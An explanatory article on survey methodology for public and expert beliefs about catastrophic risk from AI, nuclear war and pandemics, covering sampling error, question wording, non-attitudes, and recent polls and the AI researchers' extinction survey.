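# How surveys measure public belief in catastrophic risk from AI, nuclear war and pandemics

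## What these surveys ask and how they are taken

Surveys of public belief in catastrophic risk ask the public about events that could kill much or all of humanity. Pollsters have asked about nuclear war since the 1940s and now also ask about pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some questions are about how worried people are and others about how probable an event is, and the results differ greatly. In September 2026, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. In a 2018 online study, the median American participant gave a 1% chance that humanity would die out from any cause within 50 years. Both results can be accurate, because a person can think an outcome unlikely and still worry about it.

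Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but not everyone. Survey designers set different thresholds for a catastrophe, often 10% of people, or about 800 million deaths today. A war that killed 90% of people would be a global catastrophe but not extinction. Respondents may confuse the two unless the question explains the difference.

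Both kinds of event are hard to estimate because they have little or no base rate, meaning a record of how often something has happened before. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and past fires, but human extinction has never happened. That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only a species that had survived could be taking surveys. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in August 1945. Pandemics come closer to having a base rate, but none in modern times has killed a tenth of humanity, and no AI system has caused a disaster on anything like that scale. Without a good base rate, respondents must rely on something else, perhaps a news story or a general sense of where the world is heading.

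### Samples, weighting and the margin of error

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks by questioning a small part of it. The strongest basis for such an estimate is a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. The pollster picks at random from a list that covers almost everybody, such as all US residential addresses. Probability samples were the standard for decades, but their rising cost has made cheaper methods popular, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2022). The main alternative is the opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often after seeing an advertisement or being offered a reward.

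Neither method produces a sample that matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose half of a sample has a university degree but only 35% of adults do. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, typically adjusts its polls on 12 characteristics. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured and can compare with the population. If people who join online panels think more about technology than their neighbours of the same age and education, the usual weights will not remove the difference. Gallup advises against opt-in samples for topics closely tied to internet access, and AI may well be one of them. Panels also attract some people who answer carelessly or dishonestly, which is why Pew Research Center (2026) compared ways of removing bogus cases from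 an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults.

The margin of error describes how far a sample's result is likely to be from the result of interviewing everyone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points. About one time in 20, the true figure will lie outside the range. Doubling the sample to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one point, according to the worked figures in AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). The margin for a subgroup of 200 is 6.9 points, so an ordinary poll's findings about a group such as young men are much less precise than its headline result. The margin is widest for results near 50% and falls to about 1.4 points when 5% of 1,000 people give an answer.

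The formula for the margin of sampling error assumes random selection, so it does not apply to an opt-in panel. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which is presented the same way but depends on a statistical model of how the volunteers relate to everyone else. AAPOR urges caution with these intervals because the model's assumptions are hard to check. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk by a veteran US pollster, quotes AAPOR's blunter position that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading".

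Even for a probability sample, the margin of error covers only chance variation in who was picked. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists three other sources of error of similar importance: people missing from the list used to draw the sample, people who decline to take part, and people who misunderstand the question or misreport their views. In several studies, the average total error was about twice the published margin.

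The margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. If a pollster asked every adult in the country a loaded question, the sampling error would be zero, but the wording would bias the answers just as much. In March 2026 the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris found that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. That 31-point gap is about ten times a typical margin of error. Part of it may reflect a real difference in meaning, since a path suggests conditions and an amnesty suggests none, but a reader who saw only one of the two numbers would not know how different the other was. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, reported swings of 20 to 60 points from wording across several issues.

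### The split-sample experiment

To test how a question's design affects the answers, researchers use a split-sample experiment, which NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) calls a split-ballot experiment. They divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of the question. In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they worry about a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and another 1,000 whether they worry about a pandemic that kills 800 million people. Both versions describe the same event, but 40% of the first group say yes, compared with 52% of the second. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points between two groups of this size, so most of the 12-point gap must come from the wording.

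Random assignment justifies this conclusion. If respondents had chosen their own version, or if the pollster had asked one version in spring and the other in autumn, the groups might have differed in their politics or in the news they had just read. Pew Research Center used the method in January 2019, when it asked half of its respondents about "good" jobs in their area and the other half about jobs. The two halves described the local job market differently. The experiment measures the difference between the two versions but cannot determine which comes closer to what people really think.

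### The parts of a question

The 2018 study, which a research intern ran in July of that year, is a useful example. Participants completed a sentence by typing the percent chance that humans would "be wiped out" in the next 50, 100 or 500 years. Some participants read "go extinct" instead, which made no difference to their estimates. A pollster could instead have asked how concerned people were or whether they agreed with a statement. Participants typed their percentage into an empty box, whereas other surveys provide verbal categories, a slider or odds such as 1 in 1,000. They had no list of other threats to rank extinction against. The respondents were 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Their median age was 36, and 55% had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share.

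A survey designer can change any of these parts without changing the subject. News reports usually give the subject and the percentage but omit most of the rest.

### Reported beliefs and improvised answers

Survey respondents may not already hold the beliefs they report, though most users of polls assume they do. The classic reason to doubt this assumption comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides on policy questions between interviews. If they had been changing their minds, their opinions should have drifted further over four years than over two, but a person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer as well as their 1958 answer did.

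Converse found only one plausible model that fitted this pattern, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer as though flipping a coin. The correlation between any two interviews then depends on the relative size of the two groups, not on the time between them. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government and private business in housing and electric power, a subject remote from most people's lives, and somewhat less well for other issues. Researchers came to call the random answers non-attitudes.

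Others blamed the questions. *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of the dispute, describes how Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and traced the instability mainly to vague survey items, and how Robert Erikson rejected a literal reading of the two-group model. Tom W. Smith thought the line between having an attitude and lacking one was blurred, but he also collected evidence that many substantive answers don't reflect real opinions. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. On a 1978 question asking people to place themselves between liberal and conservative, it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Roughly one respondent in five will therefore give an opinion if the format seems to demand one, but decline if given the chance. A survey that requires people to estimate the chance of human extinction as a percentage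 probably collects numbers from such respondents too.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) proposes instead that people answer by averaging the "considerations" a question brings to mind, rather than reporting a finished opinion or answering at random. A consideration is any reason for favouring one side of an issue, and most people hold some on both sides. Those they have thought about recently are especially likely to come to mind. People who think about an issue often have many considerations to average, while those who rarely do may have only one, which then determines their answer.

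Zaller and Feldman's best-known illustration is a Cold War split-sample experiment. When asked directly, 37% of Americans would let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. The earlier question had made respondents think about fairness. Zaller and Feldman also describe a teacher who emphatically backed more government spending in one interview, citing a crisis in education, and a month later wanted spending cut because government was too big. The teacher may have held both beliefs throughout, with a different one coming to mind each time.

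Looking back on the book in which he developed the model, its co-author Zaller judged the core sound but thought he had given too little weight to opinions that political elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster. Dread of nuclear war could be such an opinion, steady and real even if people improvise the percentage they report.

*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) uses new experiments to test why people change their survey answers. In 53 surveys, the same people answered an identical two-way choice twice, minutes apart, with other questions in between. On average, 23% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. Better-worded questions did not noticeably reduce the rate, and neither did showing the same reminder before both askings, which should have made answers more stable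 if shifting considerations were the main cause. In another experiment, Jenke and King told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four separate contests. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% did not. Jenke and King conclude that people do have preferences and that some randomness in expressing them is a normal part of human behavior.

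This is strong evidence about choices between candidates and policies. It applies less well to extinction, because Jenke and King argue against non-attitudes on the major issues of the day and grant that everyone lacks preferences on some subjects. Their results also don't undercut the effect of context on average answers, since the reminders that did not make individuals' answers steadier did shift what people chose.

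This disagreement affects how to interpret survey figures on catastrophic risk. If respondents report a belief they already hold, two wordings that give different results both measure that belief imperfectly, and better questions should give results closer to it. If respondents form an answer when asked, there may be no single belief to measure, and each result describes how people respond to a particular question.

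The 2018 study contains evidence for both views. After each estimate, participants rated their confidence on a slider from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). The median was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500 years, and the most common rating was 100 for all three. The researcher had expected far more doubt, because people in a few earlier interviews had been very uncertain. But when the survey platform invited general feedback at the end, about 49 of the 395 participants wrote that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Nobody had asked them about this, so the true number is probably higher. About 94 called the survey thought-provoking or similar.

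The published results do not link comments to confidence ratings, so the 49 may have been among the less confident. Even if they were not, high confidence is weak evidence of a settled belief. Zaller and Feldman's teacher, for example, was emphatic both times. The confidence slider also came without instructions, and a participant who typed 0% or 1% may have used it to say "I am sure this won't happen", which is easier to be sure of than a number. Asking the same participants the same question a month later, with "don't know" as an option, would have been a better test of how far the estimates reflected actual beliefs.

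## Concern, likelihood and agreement are different measurements

In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. That month, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger from AI.

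The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presented a poll conducted with YouGov, which draws its samples from an opt-in panel. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* updated a question the company has asked repeatedly since 2023. Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September. The table also includes a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 because it asked about likelihood.

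| Poll | Event | What respondents rated | Result | Date | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Concern, from "very" to "not at all" | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults |
| Politico/Public First | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | Size of the risk, from "almost certain" to very small or none | 63% moderate or higher | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online |
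| CBS News/YouGov | AI models act on their own to harm people | Worry | Most worried | Released 18 September 2026 | US adults |
| YouGov | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Concern, from "very" to "not at all" | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned | September 2026 | US adults |
| Yahoo/YouGov | AI will destroy humanity | Likelihood | 53% likely | October 2025 | US adults |

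The events in the second column differ in severity. A system could threaten human survival without ending it, and an AI model could harm people by causing a single fatal accident. Quinnipiac's wording also includes "could" and "potentially", so respondents only had to be concerned that a threat was possible. That probably helps explain why 73% of all respondents in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned, compared with 61% of liberals in YouGov's.

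Journalists often report all of these results as fear. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's article, which uses the word "terrified", both describe the Politico poll, but the 63% comes from a question about how large the risk is. A person can rate a risk as moderate and feel little fear of it, as many drivers do with car crashes.

The Politico result also depends on which answers the writer counts. Seventeen percent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant", 26% called it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. A headline could have given 17%, 37% or 63% without misreporting any answer. "Moderate" is the hardest of the three higher ratings to interpret, because one person might use it for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance. Some respondents may have been repeating a judgement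 they had just heard on the news. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Two polls that both ask about likelihood can also disagree. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, compared with the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. However, only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

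Quinnipiac's respondents also had different dangers in mind. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% had no opinion. Many of the 73% may therefore fear a terrorist or a government with powerful AI more than an AI system that escapes human control. The CBS News result is compatible with this, because people can worry about autonomous models and still worry more about the people using them.

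### Why concern is not a probability

People may be concerned about an event because they think it is likely or because they think it would be terrible. YouGov has repeatedly asked "How concerned, if at all, are you" about the possibility that AI will end the human race. In 2023, David Moss, a survey researcher, criticised this question because a single answer mixes the two beliefs, and he thought the wording probably biased the results.

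In an invented example, Anna thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and finds even that chance appalling. Ben thinks the chance is 30%, but he is 80 and seldom thinks about the distant future. Both choose "somewhat concerned" in a survey. A pollster who asks only about concern cannot tell that Ben's estimate is 30 times as high as Anna's.

People who agree on how bad human extinction would be and how likely it is can still differ in how concerned they are, because they respond differently to a small chance of an enormous loss. An outcome that bad can justify concern at almost any probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A person who gave 1%, the median answer in the 2018 study, could sensibly be very concerned. Another person with the same estimate could just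 as sensibly decide that a 99% chance of survival is good enough.

A pollster can separate beliefs about likelihood and severity by asking respondents, in separate questions, how likely the event is, how bad it would be, and how concerned they are. Cross-tabulating the answers would show how many people are concerned about something they think improbable. The pollster would also have to vary the order of the questions, since someone who has just said that extinction is unlikely may feel some pressure to report less concern.

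### Nine ways for humanity to end

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely they thought each one was. For nuclear weapons, 66% were at least somewhat concerned and 70% thought extinction at least somewhat likely. The corresponding figures were 46% and 44% for AI, and 42% and 62% for an act of God.

Concern depends on more than likelihood and severity. Every cause on the list has the same outcome, so if only those two mattered, the causes would come in the same order on both measures. But an act of God was 18 points ahead of AI on likelihood and 4 points behind it on concern. 62% of respondents said an act of God was likely to end humanity and only 42% were concerned about it, so at least 20% must have thought it likely without being concerned. Some believers may expect the end of the world as part of a divine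 plan and even look forward to it. Others may see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent. A survey that asked only about concern would miss both groups.

The results for AI look more consistent, with 46% concerned and 44% calling extinction likely, but these may not be the same people. Everyone who thought extinction from AI was likely might also have been concerned. It is also possible in theory that none of them were, since the two groups add up to only 90% of the sample. Only a cross-tabulation could show the actual overlap. For nuclear weapons, the two figures are 66% and 70%, which add up to 136%, so at least 36% of respondents were concerned and also thought extinction was likely.

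The likelihood answers are not probabilities either. YouGov found that 67% of respondents thought a world war at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, alongside the 70% for nuclear weapons and 62% for an act of God. Some overlap is reasonable, since a nuclear world war would count under two of these headings. But at least 32% must have rated both nuclear weapons and an act of God at least somewhat likely, and only one of these could wipe out humanity. If they meant a better than even chance of each, the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%. Most of these people probably meant something weaker, such as "I can imagine it happening", or answered about each cause without thinking of the others.

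Some people also express concern about almost anything on a list. One in ten respondents was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion and a global inability to have children. These people make up about 10 percentage points of the 46% who were concerned about AI. Another 17% were not concerned about any cause. The remaining respondents, nearly three quarters, distinguished between the causes, so only their answers indicate how AI compares with other threats.

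Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. That counts against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from unfamiliarity with it. However, people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other causes, so part of the gap may reflect a general difference in how the two groups answer questions about disasters. Age may also explain some of the gap, if younger people both use AI more and worry more.

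### Agreeing with a statement

Another common format is to ask people whether they agree with a statement. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. In a survey of US adults in June 2023, 59% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but 68% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all.

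These results don't conflict. Because 59% and 68% add up to 127%, at least 27% of adults must have agreed with the statement while worrying little or not at all. Most people hold similar views about other dangers. For example, someone may think the government should inspect bridges but cross them every day without worrying. The statement is about what the world should do, and a person could agree with it while putting the chance of extinction at one in a thousand.

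A person may also think AI is likely to destroy humanity but disagree that preventing this should be a global priority, perhaps because they consider prevention hopeless or want governments to deal with poverty first. Neither agreement nor disagreement therefore reliably shows how probable a person thinks the catastrophe is.

Survey respondents can also endorse any number of global priorities without giving anything up, whereas a government that takes on a new one has to find money and staff for it. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, particularly if they have no firm view. This statement also benefited from placing AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already took seriously. The policy questions in the September 2026 polls, such as whether companies should pause development, similarly measure support for an action but not the reason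 for it.

Daily worry is also a limited measure because it depends on how often a subject comes up in a person's life. A survey earlier in 2023 estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all about AI, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot. More people expected AI to do good (48%) than harm (31%). In April of that year, 46% of YouGov's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Many of them evidently did not worry about this from day to day but reported concern when a pollster raised the possibility, which fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever considerations a question brings to mind.

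The right format depends on what a researcher wants to know. Questions about daily worry can show whether AI makes people anxious, and questions about likelihood can show what people expect to happen. Questions about agreement can show whether the public would accept a priority that someone else has proposed. Problems arise when a writer treats the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another.

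### One question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov's concern question mixes probability with severity, but YouGov has asked it repeatedly in the same words. It is therefore more useful for measuring changes in belief than the level of belief.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults the question on 3 April 2023. Of them, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not concerned at all, while 13% were not sure. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% to 43% by 20 November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. The trade publication MarketingProfs reported that the share was 36% in a YouGov survey run from 27 November to 3 December 2024, and 49% among respondents who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in late June.

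Some of these changes may be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the margins of the individual polls. YouGov gave a margin of about 4 points for its June 2025 survey of 1,112 people. The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.9, and the extra point presumably allows for weighting. If the March 2025 poll had the same margin, the difference between the two would have to exceed about 5.7 points to be clearly more than chance, and the 6-point rise barely does. The 3-point drop during 2023 is about as large as chance could produce after allowing for weighting, but the 10-point drop between April 2023 and December 2024 is far too large to be chance. All these margins are approximate because YouGov's panel is opt-in.

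Keeping a question's wording constant can cancel out a bias when polls are compared. Suppose the phrase "how concerned" always adds 15 points to the share of people who seem to fear extinction. A true 25% then appears as 40%, and a true 35% appears as 50%. Both readings are wrong, but the 10-point difference is right. A single reading can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how large the bias is. Not every change of wording matters. In YouGov's 2023 tests on a proposed six-month pause in AI development, the versions differed by only about 3 points. But a pollster who keeps the wording fixed doesn't have to test whether a change would matter.

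This works only if the bias stays the same, and several things could change it. The word "AI" may have suggested a new chatbot to many respondents in April 2023 and an agent that operates a computer by itself in 2026. Neighbouring questions can also change. The June 2025 survey included questions about deepfakes, jobs and human dependence on technology, which may have made respondents gloomier if they saw any of them before the extinction question. The 2023 polls also covered a slightly different population, US adults, while the 2025 survey covered adult citizens.

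A small change in a question's wording can make its results impossible to compare with earlier ones. In February and March 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens a nearly identical question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. Respondents may have thought of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or nothing in particular, so comparing this figure with the 43% from June 2025 does not show whether concern about AI had levelled off.

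In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Concern about extinction barely moved between December and March but rose between March and June, so it doesn't simply follow the general mood about AI. YouGov also found that worry about losing a job or working hours to AI hardly changed among American workers, at 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. People could therefore become more or less concerned about extinction without changing their minds about their own jobs.

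Repeated questions are also the best evidence on whether the events of September 2026 changed opinion. It is unclear from the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll alone whether the resignation at Anthropic raised concern or whether the figure would have been just as high in August. Quinnipiac did repeat a different question from its March 2026 poll, on whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. The warnings may have affected views about human survival, but they had no visible effect on what people expected from AI day to day.

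### A political divide

The clearest change in answers to YouGov's repeated question is in the gap between liberals and conservatives. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points under simple random sampling, and perhaps 11 after allowing for weighting. The one-point change among conservatives could easily be noise.

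The 2023 figures rule out the idea that liberals are by nature more anxious about technology, which the 2026 figures alone might suggest. A more plausible explanation is that people take cues from politicians they trust. President Trump has played down fears about AI and made its development an economic priority, which may have reassured conservatives and alarmed liberals. Some worried moderates may also have started calling themselves liberal since 2023, which would raise the liberal figure without anybody changing their mind about AI. YouGov could test this by asking the same individuals again.

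The divide probably began before the September resignation. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" and found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The wording was different and the comparison was by party instead of ideology, but the gap was in the same direction.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to call it "almost certain". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, reports a much wider gap on the risks of AI in general, which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called "very serious". Those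 risks include jobs, privacy, misinformation and anything else respondents associate with AI, and some of these subjects already divide the parties. The YouGov figures also count only the strongest answer, while the Politico totals combine three. "Democrats fear AI more than Republicans" would be an accurate summary of both polls, but the gap was 24 points in YouGov's and 10 in Politico's.

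## How wording, question order and added arguments change answers

YouGov's first poll on AI and human extinction, run on 3 April 2023, drew comments on social media and in the press about how the company had asked its questions. The extinction question came last of three, after one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and one about a pause in AI development, which mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents had therefore just read a warning when they were asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

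From 7 to 11 April, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens a reworked set of questions. It dropped the question about human intelligence and asked about the pause only after the extinction questions. The survey first asked how likely humanity was to die out within various periods, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause. It then listed AI as one of nine possible causes. Respondents rated how likely AI was to end humanity before they rated their concern, and the 10% who thought it impossible skipped the concern question. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and the split between the two answers hardly changed.

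The screening probably made little difference, because few people who think an event impossible would say that it concerns them. The bigger weakness is that several things changed at once. For example, removing the warning could have lowered concern by five points while opening with human extinction raised it by five, leaving the total unchanged. Separating these effects would take a split-sample experiment for each change. Even so, the repeat result makes it less likely that the warning alone produced the high figure in the first poll.

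The second poll included one experiment, on support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. YouGov randomly assigned respondents to a bare question, to the original wording, which cited an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders, or to a version that also quoted the letter's critics.

| Version of the pause question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| First poll: cites the open letter | 69% | 13% |
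| Second poll: bare question | 57% | 22% |
| Second poll: cites the open letter | 61% | 19% |
| Second poll: cites the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |

Each group in the second poll had only about 333 people, so chance could produce a gap of about 7 points between two of them, and a real effect of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Two groups that read the same words a few days apart differed by 8 points, twice the largest gap between wordings within the second poll. The open letter was more recent news during the first poll, and those respondents had just been thinking about AI overtaking human intelligence. Respondents to the second poll had just considered eight other ways humanity could end, which may have made AI look less urgent.

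The 2018 study of 395 Americans, which found similar estimates for "go extinct" and "be wiped out", also had limited statistical power. If about half of the participants saw each wording, the average 50-year estimates would have had to differ by about 3 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and the overall average was only 8%. The experiment rules out a large effect, such as a doubling of the average, but not a small one.

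### Naming a cause of extinction

Naming a cause of human extinction had a much larger effect. In YouGov's second poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general. The figure was 46% when the question named AI as the cause, too small a difference to mean much, but it was 52% for climate change, 53% for a pandemic and 66% for nuclear weapons. At least 23% of respondents must therefore have been concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity but not concerned about the end of humanity in general.

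If these answers were judgements of likelihood, they would break a basic rule of probability. An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that contains it. Every future in which nuclear weapons kill everyone is also a future in which everyone dies, so

P(extinction from nuclear weapons) ≤ P(extinction from any cause).

The same holds for AI, pandemics and every other cause. Rating the specific event as more likely than the broader one is called the conjunction fallacy, the term YouGov used for its own result. The wider term "conjunction effect" also covers ratings of worry, where "fallacy" may be too harsh.

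Answers to the poll's likelihood questions come closer to a real contradiction. While 70% of respondents thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, only 51% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years. To be consistent, anyone who thought the first but rejected the second would have to expect a nuclear extinction more than a thousand years from now, which is an odd forecast for weapons that already exist. However, another 19% were unsure about the thousand-year question, and some of them may have found a named cause easier to judge.

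One cause of extinction can't be more probable than extinction from any cause, but it can worry people more. A woman of 85 may be at peace with the thought of dying and still dread dying of dementia. Similarly, someone may accept that humanity will die out one day, as other species have, and be appalled that it might happen in a war that people chose to start. Naming a cause also gives people more to draw on when they answer. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, "the end of the human race" brings few considerations to mind, while "nuclear weapons" may bring Hiroshima, the Cold War and recent news.

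The differences between age groups support this explanation. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and older. Concern that nuclear weapons would end humanity did not vary with age, at roughly two thirds. It therefore exceeded concern about any cause by only about 4 points among the under-30s, but by more than 30 points among the older group. Older Americans lived through decades of nuclear stand-off, and the general question may have sounded to them like one about the distant future. Naming AI as the cause made almost no difference, with 60% of the younger group and 30% of the older group concerned.

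Naming a cause can also lower concern. 37% were concerned about an asteroid and 25% about an alien invasion, both below the 43% for extinction in general. These results are logical, and they suggest that a cause has to be vivid and believable before naming it raises concern above the general figure.

Question order may explain part of the 23-point gap between the general question and the one naming nuclear weapons. YouGov always asked the general question first, and some respondents may have become more concerned about extinction as they worked through the survey. Asking half the sample in the reverse order would show how much of the gap comes from question order and how much from naming nuclear weapons.

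### The same effect among AI researchers

AI researchers showed a similar pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. This was the third wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, after 2016 and 2022. Each researcher answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. Nearly all of them also answered a question that asked them to assume machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

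| What researchers gave a probability for | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

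Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. A terrorist could also design a virus with the help of an AI system that obeys every instruction. The general question covers everything in the loss-of-control question, so its answers should be at least as high, but they were lower. The two means differ by 3.2 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2.3 with groups of this size. Grace and colleagues had found the same medians, 5% and 10%, in 2022, although only about 150 people had answered each version.

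The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference between the groups. Most people choose round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Just over half of those asked about loss of control (51.4%) gave 10% or more, compared with less than half in the other groups. If a few percent of them had answered below 10% instead, the medians would have been the same.

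Part of the effect may come from an ambiguity in the question. Some researchers, asked for the probability of "human inability to control" AI "causing" extinction, may have assumed that humans would lose control and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow. That chance could reasonably be higher than the chance of extinction overall. A 10% chance of extinction if humans lose control is consistent with a 5% chance overall, as long as the chance of losing control is about 50% and other routes to extinction add little.

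The lowest mean in the table, 9%, comes from a question that should have produced higher answers, because it assumed that human-level machines would arrive and its worst category covered any extremely bad outcome. The format probably explains the low figure. Researchers who assigned the worst outcome a higher probability had to lower the probability of another outcome, whereas the direct questions let them name any number. In the same survey, wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people, shifting them by decades.

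### The dispute over the researchers' survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk instead of a survey about how much to worry.

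Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that the survey was partly funded by organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to existential risk.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that the team randomised the variants to check whether small changes in framing would alter the answers, and that all four versions produced a median of at least 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who were already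 worried. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of advanced AI.

The last result is good evidence that safety enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure by responding in large numbers. It does less to address Dietterich's complaint, which is about what the questions suggest to everyone who reads them. All four versions mention human extinction, so comparing them shows how much the surrounding words matter, but not what researchers would answer if the survey had not raised extinction first. A better test would ask half the sample for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome without giving an example, then ask them to describe what they had in mind.

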